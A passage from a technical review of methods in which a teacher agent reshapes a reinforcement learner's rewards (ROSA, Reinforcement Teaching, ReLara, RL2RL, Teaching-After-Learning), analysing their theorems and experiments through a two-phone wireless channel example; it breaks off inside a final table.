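Another theorem concerns learning speed. After some finite number of updates, the learner with a teacher does at least as well as it would have done alone. The theorem sets no upper limit on that number and does not rule out the learner doing equally well without the teacher. A result about the end of learning also cannot establish much about speed. Once the novelty bonus has faded, the adjustments add up to zero and each activation still lowers the teacher's score, so the teacher scores highest if it never intervenes. Any benefit has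 to come earlier, and the evidence for that is experimental.

The published pseudocode also differs from the theory because it has no explicit step that sets the teacher's number to zero when the adjustments switch on or off. Without that step, a term is left over at each end of a stretch, and the total may depend on what the learner does. Bahrpeyma says ROSA converges under the assumptions of its game, but does not class it among the methods that preserve the best policies exactly.

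### ROSA in mazes and video games

The main baseline was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm for training a neural network to choose actions. ROSA's teacher and learner both use it too. Mguni and colleagues also compared ROSA with two curiosity methods, RND and ICM, which reward the learner for novelty, and with two methods that learn or reweight bonuses.

They built or borrowed three mazes to test particular abilities:

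- One maze had an easily reached exit worth 0.5 and a harder one worth 1. Partway through training, the learner began to abandon the first exit for the second, and the teacher had placed its rewards along the path to the better one.
- Another had two rooms joined by a gateway, with a reward only at the goal. ROSA solved it and the other methods failed. Its teacher had concentrated rewards around the gateway.
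- In the last, a large area contained no reward at all. RND kept rewarding the learner for exploring it, while ROSA's teacher learned to ignore it.

ROSA's advantage was less consistent on larger tasks. The method clearly beat the best alternative at balancing a pole on a cart and at the video game Gravitar, and roughly matched it at Solaris and Super Mario. In Solaris, the two curiosity methods started well but then deteriorated sharply, while ROSA did not.

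Without switching, ROSA adjusted rewards in every state and needed almost 50,000 more steps to reach an average return of 0.5 in the maze with two exits. But the penalty for switching on had to be set by hand. ROSA worked best with a penalty between about 0.01 and 0.1, and Mguni and colleagues left how to choose it to future work.

Another experiment tested whether the teacher adapts to the learner it has. One learner acted more randomly than the other, so it often drifted towards the worse of two exits. The teacher counteracted the drift by adding larger rewards around the starting point, whereas a fixed bonus would have been the same for both learners.

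### Making the learner's progress part of the state

Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Teaching*, deal with the moving problem by making the learner part of the teaching MDP. The state is the learner's full set of parameters, such as its neural network weights, and each transition is the learner's update to those parameters. The teacher's actions change some part of the learning process that the learner does not control.

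Chuang and colleagues had already used a learner's Q-table as part of the state, but their teacher knew the target policy. Lewandowski and colleagues need only a measure of performance, such as the learner's return on the task. Each teaching episode starts with an untrained learner and ends when the learner reaches a set level of performance. The teacher receives a reward of −1 for every step until then.

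The teacher treats a beginner and a half-trained learner as two different states. If the learner's update depends only on its current parameters and on randomly drawn data, the teacher's action in a given state always has the same range of effects, so the teacher's problem does not change as the learner trains. However, the teacher has to train many learners from scratch before it can help a new one. ROSA's teacher, by contrast, learns while a single learner trains.

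### Summarising a learner by its behaviour

Raw parameters make a poor description of a learner. Even a small classifier in these experiments had 19,000 of them, with little visible structure, and a teacher trained on one network's parameters could not use those of a differently built network. Lewandowski and colleagues instead summarise the learner by what it does, using what they call a parametric-behavior embedder:

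1. Take a random batch of inputs, such as states the learner has visited.
2. Record the learner's output for each one, such as its action values or its preferred action.
3. Use a neural network to turn each pair of input and output into a list of numbers.
4. Combine these lists into one, in a way that does not depend on their order.

The teacher sees only the final list. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that a large enough batch keeps the information that matters for teaching, though they support this with experiments, not a proof. In one test, a batch of 64 inputs beat both raw parameters and a hand-picked description, and larger batches worked better.

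### Learning progress as a potential

A reward of −1 per step shows the teacher how long the whole process took but not which of its actions helped. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore add the change in the learner's performance. If m(θ) is the performance of a learner with parameters θ, and an update changes them to θ′, the teacher receives

−1 + m(θ′) − m(θ)

The added part is an undiscounted potential-based bonus, with the learner's performance as the potential. If a classifier's accuracy goes from 0.2 to 0.5, then 0.4, then 0.9, the teacher receives bonuses of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5. The teacher thus gets immediate feedback that accuracy fell after its second action. The bonuses add up to the final accuracy minus the initial accuracy, here 0.7, regardless of the values in between.

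Here potential-based shaping speeds up the teacher's learning, not the learner's. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that the shaping does not change the best teaching policy. Strictly, the total reward can still vary with how far the learner exceeds the required performance, but when performance is measured by accuracy, this variation is smaller than the effect of one extra step.

### Curricula and step sizes

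In one set of experiments, the teacher chose a curriculum, a sequence of easier tasks leading up to the one the learner had to master. It picked the learner's starting position in a small maze and in Four Rooms, a larger grid world. In Fetch Reach, it picked the range of goals for a simulated robot arm. Lewandowski and colleagues then tested the trained teacher on new learners.

The table gives the area under the learner's performance curve, averaged over ten runs. A higher number means faster learning, a better final result or both.

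| Teacher | Four Rooms | Fetch Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Embedder and learning-progress reward | 26.5 | 34.6 |
| Raw parameters instead of the embedder | 2.1 | 13.9 |
| Hand-picked description instead of the embedder | 24.6 | 31.2 |
| −1 per step, without learning progress | 20.3 | 16.5 |

The embedder was far better than raw parameters but only slightly better than the hand-picked description, and in Fetch Reach that difference was not statistically significant. Its main advantage may be that nobody has to design a new description for each problem.

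In the other set, the learner was an image or data classifier, and the teacher controlled its step size, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. This is a hard test because Adam, a widely used training method, already adapts its updates and does well with a constant step size. On a difficult artificial task, the embedder was the only description that let the teacher improve considerably on Adam with the best constant step size. A teacher trained only on randomly generated data also sped up learning on images of handwritten digits and clothing, even for a type of network it had never taught. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, the best constant step size still did better than the teacher.

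None of these experiments adjusted the learner's rewards, although the framework allows it. They adjusted starting positions, goals and step sizes, which the base station cannot control. Such controls can also be much more powerful than rewards. In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, a teacher that could place the learner in any state avoided the exponential teaching times that a teacher limited to rewards could face.

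### ReLara: teacher and learner trained side by side

Ma, Sima and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with An Assistant Reward Agent*, returned to adjusting rewards. Their method, ReLara, trains a "reward agent" (the teacher) and a "policy agent" (the learner) together from scratch. At each step:

1. The learner chooses an action.
2. The teacher sees the state and the action, and produces an adjustment within a fixed range.
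3. The environment produces the task reward.
4. The learner trains on the task reward plus β times an adjustment, where β is a weight between 0 and 1. The teacher trains on the task reward alone.

The teacher's environment consists of the task and the learner together. Its full state includes the learner's parameters, as in Reinforcement Teaching, but ReLara's teacher cannot observe them. Ma and colleagues argue that the learner's actions give indirect evidence about its parameters. A single action is weak evidence, though, because a beginner and an expert may well act the same way in a given state.

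In ReLara, the teacher and the learner both store past steps and train on them repeatedly, so changes in one can make the other's data outdated. When the learner reuses an old step, the current teacher generates a new reward adjustment for it. The teacher's stored steps are not updated in this way, so they still reflect how earlier versions of the learner behaved. They also contain the adjustments the teacher proposed at the time, not the new ones the learner trains on. The teacher's data therefore do not directly show how any particular adjustment affected the learner.

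ReLara does not penalize the teacher for adjusting rewards, and the adjustments do not have to be potential-based. Ma and colleagues say the learner's best policy stays consistent with the task because the teacher pursues no other objective. But a teacher with the right objective can still produce misleading rewards, especially before it has learned much.

Ma and colleagues think the early, nearly random rewards help because they push the learner in varied directions when the task gives no feedback. In a task where a car has to reach a flag, the teacher's reward adjustments were roughly uniform noise for the first 50,000 steps. By 100,000 steps, the teacher was giving higher rewards for positions near the flag.

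### Gains without a proof

Ma and colleagues tested ReLara on ten simulated control tasks that gave a reward of 1 for achieving the objective and 0 otherwise. ReLara's learner uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that encourages varied actions, so comparing it with plain SAC shows how the same kind of learner performs without a teacher. The table gives average returns over training for six of the tasks.

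| Task | ReLara | SAC alone | ROSA | PPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot stands up | 28.7 | 15.9 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Four-legged robot crawls a set distance | 67.8 | 9.6 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Humanoid robot keeps its height | 160.3 | 4.6 | 152.4 | 138.1 |
| Robot arm touches a point | 103.6 | 45.0 | 0.3 | 110.4 |
| Robot arm pushes a cube to a target | 58.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Car reaches a flag | 0.89 | −0.05 | −0.90 | 0.93 |

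ReLara did better than SAC alone on all ten tasks, and had the highest average of the seven methods on eight. The gain varied greatly. Only ReLara learned to push the cube, but RND scored within one point of it on the humanoid task. PPO did better than ReLara at touching a point with the arm, and both PPO and RND did better than it with the car. Ma and colleagues attribute this to ReLara's initial period of random behaviour, which delays learning.

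ROSA did worse than plain PPO on six of the ten tasks. Its theorem applies only after an unspecified number of updates, so these results do not contradict it, but they show that the theorem guarantees little within a realistic training run.

Ma and colleagues also removed the teacher for half of the training. The learner took longer to find a good policy when the teacher was absent in the first half, and its performance fluctuated more when the teacher was absent in the second. The weight β often worked best at 0.2 or 0.3, and larger values made results more variable. Ma and colleagues expect ReLara to help mainly when task rewards are rare, and warn that the teacher may be unnecessary or harmful in tasks with frequent, informative rewards.

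They acknowledge that they have no formal proof of convergence, but suggest that if each party's algorithm converges in its own setting, training the two together should converge as well. This does not follow, because each algorithm's guarantee assumes a fixed problem, and here each party keeps changing the other's problem. In 2026 Bahrpeyma likewise found no theorem showing that the joint system converges or preserves the best policies.

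In a survey, Bahrpeyma counts six methods, including ROSA and ReLara, that add rewards and revise them according to measured performance, and classes none of them as preserving the best policies exactly. Bahrpeyma does not consider revising rewards this way incompatible with preserving the best policies, and suggests having the teacher learn a potential instead of the reward itself.

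## 2023: teaching as a decision problem that contains the learner

ROSA and ReLara help a learner reach a goal it already has. The base station's task is harder because it has to get phone 1 to use a channel that phone 1's own rewards discourage, without knowing in advance which channel that is. In March 2023 Yang and colleagues published RL2RL ("RL to teach RL"), a general method for teachers in this position. It treats the learner as part of the teacher's environment, so the teacher can use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to work out both what to teach and how to teach it.

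Chuang and colleagues had already put a learner's Q-table into the teacher's state, but their teacher knew the target. Yang and colleagues also mention a 2020 paper by Zhang, Ma, Singla and Zhu, which briefly discussed using reinforcement learning to carry out a reward-poisoning attack. That attacker had to know the target policy, the exact workings of the task and the learner's algorithm. An RL2RL teacher doesn't need to know any of these, but it has to practise on many learners.

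### Two rewards for every action

In this model, every action produces two rewards. The learner receives the task reward, X, after any adjustment. The system-level reward, Y, measures how much the action helped the teacher's goal, and only the teacher sees it. The teacher also sees the task's states, the learner's actions and the original task rewards.

The teacher works with one learner at a time. After a fixed number of training episodes, a new learner with an empty history replaces the current one.

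The two-phone example needs a few additions to fit this model. Suppose a transmission earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose also that the base station can measure Y, the share of the two phones that a broadcast on the chosen channel would have reached. Y averages 0.45 on channel A and 0.70 on channel B. The base station teaches each phone for 100 rounds before the next one arrives, and every new phone has the same average rewards as phone 1.

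### The teaching MDP

The teacher's own decision problem has the usual parts of an MDP:

- The state contains the learner's history, meaning the task states it has visited, the actions it has taken and the adjusted rewards it has received. It also contains the current task state, the action the learner has just taken, the values of X and Y that followed, and the next task state.
- The teacher's action is the adjustment, a, which it picks from a finite list. If the task's rewards have natural limits, the adjusted reward must stay within them.
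- The teacher's reward is Y − α|a|, where α is the price per unit of adjustment.
- An episode is one learner's entire training. If a learner trains for 1,000 episodes of 50 steps each, the teacher's episode has 50,000 steps.

The probability of the next teaching state is a product of five factors:

[1 if the new history is the old one plus the latest step, otherwise 0]
× P(learner's next action, given the task state and its new history)
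× P(the task state after that)
× P(the task reward)
× P(the system-level reward)

The adjustment appears only in the first factor. The teacher changes one number in the learner's history, and everything else it achieves comes from how the learner reacts to that number. A teacher that uses an algorithm like Q-learning does not have to estimate the five factors.

The state has to include the whole history because the learner's next action may depend on all of it. Cutting a reward to 0 has a large effect on a phone that has used channel A twice and almost none on a phone that has used it 2,000 times. In *Reinforcement Teaching*, the teacher distinguishes such cases by the learner's parameters. A teacher that cannot observe those parameters can use the history instead.

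This formulation defines the best way to teach exactly, as the policy with the highest expected total of Y − α|a| over a learner's training. If α is large enough, the best policy is to leave the learner alone. Yang and colleagues point out that earlier studies of reward adjustment did not clearly define an optimum and could only guarantee performance up to a certain level, such as a total cost that grows more slowly than time.

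### One round with phone 1

Suppose phone 1 has played ten rounds. It has used A six times with five successes, and B four times with two successes. Its UCB1 scores are 1.71 for A and 1.57 for B, so it picks A in round 11.

The transmission succeeds, so X is 1. The broadcast would not have reached phone 2 on A, so Y is 0.5. The base station can leave the reward at 1 or cut it to 0. Let α be 0.2.

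| | Leave the reward at 1 | Cut it to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's score in this round | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 |
| UCB1 score of A afterwards | 1.68 | 1.54 |
| UCB1 score of B afterwards | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| Phone 1's next choice | A | B |
| Average system-level reward in the next round | 0.45 | 0.70 |

The cut costs 0.2 now and raises the expected system-level reward in the next round by 0.25. If α were 0.3, the cost would exceed the gain over those two rounds, but the cut might still produce a net gain later because the zero stays in phone 1's average.

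The base station starts without any of the numbers in the last four rows. It has to learn from experience what phones tend to do after such a cut, and that Y tends to be higher when they use B.

### Learning from one phone to the next

RL2RL is a loop that leaves open which learning algorithm the teacher uses:

1. The teacher starts with some initial policy for choosing adjustments.
2. A new learner arrives with an empty history.
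3. At every step, the teacher observes the learner's action and both rewards, chooses an adjustment with its current policy, passes on the adjusted reward, and adds it to its record of the learner's history.
4. When the learner leaves, the teacher updates its policy and returns to step 2.

The teacher improves its policy only between learners. It can still respond to a learner while teaching, because the policy takes the history into account.

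The history also leaves out the system-level rewards from earlier steps. In round 50, the base station's state contains the latest value of Y but not the values from rounds 1 to 49. The base station therefore has to use its policy to store what it learns about which channel is better, and the policy changes only between phones. With its first phone, it can collect evidence that B is the target, but under RL2RL it cannot use that evidence until the second phone arrives.

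### A guarantee over many learners

The theorem measures regret across learners. For each one, take the expected total score of the best teaching policy and subtract the expected total score of the policy the teacher actually used. Regret is the sum of these shortfalls. Yang and colleagues state that, with a suitable way of updating the policy, the following holds with high probability, up to logarithmic factors:

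regret after M learners ≤ (a polynomial in U, S and A) × √M

Here U is the number of steps the teacher spends with each learner, S the number of states in the teaching MDP, and A the number of possible adjustments. If the polynomial equals c, the average shortfall per learner is at most c/√M, which is c/10 after 100 learners and c/100 after 10,000. The average tends to zero, and in this sense the teacher converges to the best teaching policy.

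The theorem gives no guarantee for the first learner, which may get a very poor teacher. It also requires the teaching MDP to stay the same, so the learners must face the same task and either use the same learning rule or at least be drawn at random from a fixed mix of rules. By contrast, the logarithmic bounds that Shi and colleagues proved for bandits apply to learners that the teacher has never taught before.

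Yang and colleagues left the proof to a journal version, which does not seem to have appeared. In June 2026, the publication list of Cong Shen, a co-author, included the conference paper but no journal article on RL2RL, although it listed both conference and journal versions of the bandit work. Yang's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Towards Practical Reinforcement Learning Designs for Wireless Network Optimization*, presents a teaching scheme for individual learners as one of several topics, and its abstract mentions no guarantee.

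The missing proof matters less because a bound of this form follows from an earlier result. In *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018) studied a version of Q-learning that starts every entry in its table at the highest possible value and adds an uncertainty bonus, like UCB1's, to each update. They proved that its regret is at most of order √(H⁴SAT), again ignoring logarithms, where H is the number of steps in an episode and T is the total number of steps.

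Their proof covers any MDP with finitely many states, bounded rewards and episodes of fixed length, including the teaching MDP. The teacher's episode has U steps and M learners take UM steps in total, so the bound becomes √(U⁵SAM). This is a polynomial in U, S and A multiplied by √M, as Yang and colleagues state.

The guarantee depends on how the teacher explores. Jin and colleagues note that Q-learning may need exponentially many episodes if it explores only by occasionally picking a random action. A teacher with this guarantee must deliberately try adjustments whose effects it does not yet know, and its first learners bear the consequences.

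### More histories than a teacher could ever see

The bound grows with S, which is enormous in the teaching MDP because each history counts as a separate state. If a phone has two channels and its reward can be 0, 0.5 or 1, each round has six possible outcomes. After 100 rounds there are 6¹⁰⁰ possible histories, or about 6.5 × 10⁷⁷. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of states grows exponentially with the length of teaching.

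A bound on the teacher's loss is informative only if it is lower than the largest possible loss. If the teacher's score in each round lies between 0 and 1, the teacher cannot lose more than 100 points per phone. The bound from Jin and colleagues is below this only when M exceeds about U³SA. With three possible adjustments in each round, that is about 2 × 10⁸⁴ phones.

A better algorithm could not remove the dependence on S in general. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, proved that on the hardest tasks any algorithm's regret grows at least in proportion to √S. In their example, a learner chooses when to set off through a branching tree, and at the end of each branch the outcome is randomly good or bad. One action, at the end of one branch and at one time, makes the good outcome slightly more likely, and the learner has to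 find that combination by testing the possibilities. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a lower bound with the same dependence on S and notes that several recent algorithms match it.

These are worst cases over all MDPs. Teaching MDPs have a special structure, but some learners make them as hard as the tree. For example, a phone might start on A and stay there forever unless its first 20 rewards follow one particular sequence, in which case it switches to B. With three reward levels there are about 3.5 billion sequences, and the teacher can try only one per phone. Such a phone is unrealistic, but the RL2RL framework puts no restrictions on the learner's rule, so a general guarantee has to cover it.

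### Summaries of the history

UCB1 is much simpler than that phone. Its next choice depends only on how often it has tried each arm and each arm's average reward. In their bandit experiments, Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the history with these two quantities. This worked better than some simpler approaches, such as keeping only the most recent rounds.

The summary keeps everything that affects a UCB1 learner's behaviour. In the example with two channels and three reward levels, it reduces the 6¹⁰⁰ possible histories after 100 rounds to 686,901 summaries. One could apply the theorem to this smaller problem, but the bound would still become informative only after about two trillion phones.

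Getting close to the best policy would take longer still. *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (2019) converts regret bounds of this kind into the number of episodes after which a policy picked at random from those used so far is nearly optimal. The number is proportional to SA/ε², where ε is the accepted shortfall. Reducing that shortfall from 100 points out of 100 to 10 multiplies the number of phones by 100. That many phones would be enough to guarantee success, but far fewer may be enough in practice.

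In the experiments, the teacher trained a neural network with PPO or SAC. Such a network can apply what it learns from one summary to similar ones without visiting each one. But the theorem requires a finite number of states and a particular kind of exploration, so it does not cover these teachers.

Q-learners are harder to summarise. A Q-learner chooses its actions from its Q-table, so the table would be a good summary, but a teacher that sees only behaviour and rewards can reconstruct it only if it knows the learner's update rule. For their grid-world experiment, Yang and colleagues describe the Q-table as a representation of the history, then explain that the teacher's network received two maps, one of how often the learner had visited each square and one of the average reward there.

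Such maps discard the order of events, which matters to a Q-learner. For example, if an entry starts at 0, with a learning rate of 0.5 and no future reward, it ends at 0.25 when the learner receives 1 and then 0, but at 0.5 when the learner receives 0 and then 1. The number of visits and the average reward are the same. The teacher may therefore mistake two different states for one, and its adjustments will seem to have inconsistent effects. The embedder in *Reinforcement Teaching* removes the need to choose a summary by hand.

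### Five arms and three informed rivals

In the bandit experiment, the learners ran UCB1 on five arms. Yang and colleagues drew each arm's average reward for the learner at random between 0 and 1. They also picked one arm at random as the target, with an average system-level reward of 1, and gave the other four an average system-level reward of 0. The RL2RL teacher could add 1 to a reward, subtract 1 or leave it unchanged.

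They compared it with three fixed rules, all of which knew the target from the start:

- Baseline 1 leaves the target arm alone and cuts the reward from every other arm to 0. It comes from a 2022 paper by Wang, Xu and Wang, and is the same as cutting A in the phone example.
- Baseline 2 does this too, and also raises the target arm's reward to 1.
- Baseline 3 only raises the target arm's reward to 1.

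In one test, Yang and colleagues set α to 1, which penalised adjustments heavily, and averaged the results over 100 randomly generated bandits. They report that RL2RL always outperformed the baselines in this setting. They then varied α and the target arm's average reward for the learner. When that average is low, the learner has little reason to choose the target arm. The next table shows the teacher's total score, with PPO as the RL2RL teacher.

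| α | Target arm's mean for the learner | RL2RL | Baseline 1 | Baseline 2 | Baseline 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 5.1 | −21.2 | −11.2 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 21.3 | 30.1 | −8.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 49.7 | 58.2 | −4.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 25.1 | 21.2 | 33.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 38.7 | 37.5 | 38.5 | 33.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 57.7 | 68.2 | 42.5 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.9 | 23.2 | 70.6 | 37.6 |
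| 0.1 | 0.5 | 70.5 | 70.8 | 78.6 | 53.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 75.9 | 75.4 | 82.1 | 74.6 |
| Average | | 45.5 | 40.6 | 36.1 | 26.9 |

RL2RL has the best average score but ranks first in only two of the nine settings. In one of them, with α at 0.5 and a mean of 0.5, it leads Baseline 2 by 0.2, far less than each method's reported variation of more than 2 points. It wins clearly only when adjustments are expensive and the learner dislikes the arm.

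With α at 1, Baseline 1 beats RL2RL in two of the three settings, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that RL2RL always wins when the cost is high. The statement probably refers to averages. RL2RL has a higher average than Baseline 1 over these three settings (25.4 against 22.4) because Baseline 1 does so badly when the mean is 0.1. An average over 100 random bandits could hide the same pattern.

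RL2RL's overall lead also comes from those difficult arms. Without the three settings where the mean is 0.1, Baseline 1 averages 56.7 and RL2RL 52.3. Yang and colleagues instead emphasise RL2RL's consistency. It never scored below zero, while every baseline did poorly in at least one setting. This is an advantage for a teacher that must commit to one method before it knows how heavily adjustments are penalised, but the model assumes that the teacher knows this penalty, α. A teacher that also knew the target could use Baseline 2 when α is 0.1 and Baseline 1 otherwise, and would average 47.3.

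### What the scores imply about teaching

Baseline 3 scores exactly 0.0 in all three settings with α at 1, and Yang and colleagues report no variation around it. This makes sense if every adjustment had a size of 1. The teacher would then gain 1 and lose 1 each time the learner picked the target arm, and gain and lose nothing on the other arms. Baseline 2 adjusts the reward in every round, so with α at 1 it cannot finish above zero. Two of the three baselines therefore could not have scored above zero in these settings, whatever the learner did.

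The comparison omits a teacher that does nothing. Such a teacher incurs no penalty and earns 1 whenever the learner picks the target, so it also cannot score below zero. Baseline 2's score falls by 91 to 96 points for each unit increase in α, which suggests that each learner played about 100 rounds. UCB1 is still exploring a lot at that stage.

If the other four arms have means of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the UCB1 formula implies that an untaught learner would pick the target about 7, 16 or 41 times in 100 rounds when the target's mean is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. With α at 1, RL2RL scored 5.1, 21.3 and 49.7. On this rough estimate, teaching helped little or not at all with the target whose mean was 0.1, and only modestly with the other two. With α at 0.1, RL2RL scored between 66 and 76, so teaching clearly helped when it was penalised less.

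The results also show that the teacher did not reach the optimum in these experiments. Each baseline is one possible policy in the teaching MDP, so the best teaching policy must score at least as well as the best baseline, but RL2RL was between 4.7 and 10.5 points behind in the seven settings where it lost. Yang and colleagues do write that RL2RL gradually converges to the optimal strategy, and the theorem concerns what happens as the number of learners grows.

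Finding the target may not have been very difficult in this experiment. The teacher sees Y before it chooses an adjustment, and Y averages 1 for the target and 0 for everything else. If Y had little noise, the rule "subtract 1 whenever Y is near 0" would do almost the same as Baseline 1 without knowing the target. Yang and colleagues describe the arms' rewards as Gaussian, so individual readings may have been less clear. The base station's problem is harder in any case, because its averages of 0.45 and 0.70 are close together and it can learn little about which channel is better from a single reading of 0.5.

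### A second goal in a grid world

The other experiment used a task with more than one state. A Q-learner moved around a square grid, receiving −1 for every step and 1 for reaching its own goal. The teacher received 1 if the learner reached that goal, and a larger reward if it visited another square that had value only for the teacher. The teacher did not know where that square was. At every step, the learner had a 10% chance of moving in a random direction.

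Yang and colleagues show how often the learner visited each square before and after the teacher's training. They report that the teacher found the better route and taught it to the learner, which then earned a higher system-level reward than it could have alone. This supports the main idea in a setting where the teacher had to discover a place rather than pick one of five arms.

But the evidence is thin. The visit maps cover one combination of algorithms, Q-learning for the learner and PPO for the teacher. Yang and colleagues deferred the other combinations to the journal version. They do not report a comparison with another teacher, the number of learners needed for training, or the teaching cost.

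Teachers that produce the same route could differ a lot in how much reward or penalty they give in total. A teacher that penalises the unwanted choice, here the direct route, gives fewer penalties as the learner comes to avoid it, as with phone 1. A teacher that rewards the route through its own square gives a reward every time the learner takes it. Both teachers could produce the same visit maps.

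## 2023: proven bounds for teaching an unknown best action

RL2RL's guarantee depends on practice with a long series of learners. A base station with only one set of phones has to find the best channel and move the phones onto it in a single run. Shi and colleagues solved this version of the problem for bandits in 2023. Their teacher works with M learners at once, each choosing among the same K arms, and the target is the arm with the highest mean reward averaged over all the learners. Shi and colleagues proved that the teacher can keep the growth of both its regret and its teaching cost proportional to the logarithm of T, the number of rounds.

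### Guessing and aligning

A teacher that knows the target can cut all rewards from the other arms to 0, which keeps both regret and cost logarithmic. The base station could pick a channel at random and do the same. If it picks A by mistake, it cuts B's rewards to 0. The UCB1 bound then implies that phone 1 uses A in at least about 9,880 of the first 10,000 rounds and phone 2 in at least about 2,620. The base station's expected regret is at least about 3,120, compared with at most about 2,530 if it did nothing, because phone 2 would then stay on B. The regret from a wrong guess also grows in proportion to time.

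Another simple plan is to replace each phone's reward with the system-level reward. The teacher in this setting cannot observe that reward, but Shi and colleagues assume it can for comparison. Each phone then receives mean rewards of 0.45 on channel A and 0.70 on channel B, and settles on B. The drawback is that the base station must keep adjusting rewards for as long as the network runs. On channel B, phone 1 succeeds 50% of the time and phone 2 succeeds 90% of the time, so their results differ in half of all rounds. When they differ, the system-level reward is 0.5, and the base station has to move each phone's reward by 0.5 to match it. The adjustment averages 0.25 per phone per round, which adds up to at least 5,000 for the two phones over 10,000 rounds.

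### The least that teaching can cost

A teacher's regret from each UCB learner must grow at least logarithmically, because the learner keeps trying wrong arms and each such try adds to the regret. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* that a UCB learner tries every arm at least ln(t/2) times in its first t rounds, once t is large enough. This holds for any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1, because the bonus for a neglected arm keeps rising until it outweighs even a very poor average. With two arms, the result applies from about round 13,000, and by round 100,000 it guarantees 11 tries of each arm. Their version of UCB has a bonus twice as large as UCB1's, but Shi and colleagues state that UCB1 has the same property.

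Rangi and colleagues also showed that if the total adjustment grows more slowly than ln T, the learner still spends almost all its rounds on the arm it would choose without the teacher. This is because the learner tries every arm at least a logarithmic number of times, and an average of more rewards takes more adjustment to move.

This minimum depends on the limits on rewards. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, showed that adjustments totalling roughly √(ln T) are enough to redirect a UCB learner if each adjustment can be any size. A few very large penalties can keep the learner away from an arm for a long time, whereas a base station that cannot push a reward below 0 has to keep repeating its cuts. For ε-greedy learners, which try random arms at a set rate, Zuo proved a logarithmic minimum even without limits on adjustments.

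These results assume that the teacher knows the target. A teacher that has to find it first cannot do better, so Shi and colleagues aimed for regret and cost of order M ln T, where M is the number of learners. The minimum cost applies only to learners that prefer an arm other than the target. Phone 2 already prefers B, so it would need no adjustments if the base station knew that B was the target.

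### Teaching-After-Learning

Their basic method, Teaching-After-Learning (TAL), has two phases:

1. In the learning phase, the teacher notes each learner's true reward and then replaces it with a constant, the same for every arm. For UCB1 learners the constant is 1.
2. From time to time, the teacher estimates each arm's average over all the learners, with a margin of error on either side.
3. The learning phase ends when the lower end of one arm's range is at least as high as the upper end of every other arm's range. That arm becomes the target.
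4. In the teaching phase, the teacher leaves the target's rewards alone and cuts all other rewards to 0.

The constant rewards make UCB1 explore evenly. All arms have the same average reward, so their scores differ only in the uncertainty bonus, which is largest for the arm tried least. The learner therefore always picks that arm, and the numbers of tries never differ by more than one. Phone 2, which would rarely try A on its own, now tries it every other round.

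The teacher checks its estimates at the end of periods called epochs. Epoch e ends once every learner has picked every arm at least

2^(2e+3) × ln(2KT²) / M

more times, and the margin of error is then 1/2^(e+2). Each epoch halves the margin and needs four times as many new picks as the one before. The teacher uses only the new rewards for each estimate, which keeps the epochs statistically independent.

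The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the probability that an average of independent values strays far from its mean. With this many picks, the chance that a given arm's estimate misses by more than the margin is at most 1/(KT²). There are K arms and at most T epochs, so the chance that any estimate ever misses by more than the margin is at most 1/T. The teacher has to know T in advance because the formula contains it.

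### The two phones in the learning phase

For two phones, two channels and 10,000 rounds, the formula gives these numbers:

| Epoch | Total picks of each channel by each phone | Rounds so far | Margin of error | Lead needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 317 | 634 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1,585 | 3,170 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 6,655 | 13,310 | 0.031 | 0.063 |

Channel B's true lead is 0.25, exactly the lead the test requires after epoch 1, so the base station has about an even chance of stopping then. If it continues, it will almost certainly stop after epoch 2. With a true lead of only 0.1, it would usually need epoch 3, which is longer than the whole run, so it would never start teaching.

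Suppose the learning phase lasts for both epochs. The base station raises every reward to 1, which adds an average of 0.2 when phone 1 picks A and 0.5 when it picks B. For phone 2, the averages are 0.9 and 0.1. These four numbers add up to 1.7, so the cost for 1,585 picks of each kind is about 2,695. The phones also pick A 3,170 times in total, which adds about 790 to the base station's regret.

More phones would shorten the learning phase, because the teacher pools their rewards. With 20 phones and the same lead, two epochs would take about 320 rounds instead of 3,170. The total number of picks across all phones would stay the same.

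### Undoing the warm start

After 3,170 rounds, the base station has identified B as the target, but phone 1 has received 1,585 rewards of 1 from each channel. This warm start works against the teacher, because the base station must now offset A's rewards of 1 with rewards of 0.

Phone 1's true mean on B is 0.5. It takes another 1,585 zeros to bring A's average down to that level, and the uncertainty bonus raises the number further. The phone largely stops picking A once A's whole score falls below B's true mean. After n zeros this condition is

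1,585 / (1,585 + n) + √(2 ln T / (1,585 + n)) ≤ 0.5

which gives n of about 2,110. For phone 2, whose mean on B is 0.9, n is only about 390. A learner that likes the target forgets a false impression of the other arms much sooner.

(The proof that Shi and colleagues published sets this threshold slightly too low. For phone 1 it allows about 1,600 zeros, which leave A's score at 0.57. The correct threshold grows at the same rate as their final bound, so the theorem still holds.)

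Phone 1 does not receive all 2,110 zeros within 10,000 rounds. B's average also starts at 1 and takes thousands of rounds to fall towards 0.5, so B keeps looking better than it is. UCB1 keeps the two scores nearly equal during this time. Solving for the point where they balance in round 10,000 gives the following estimates:

| | Phone 1 | Phone 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks of A in the learning phase | 1,585 | 1,585 |
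| Picks of A in the teaching phase | 1,160 | 240 |
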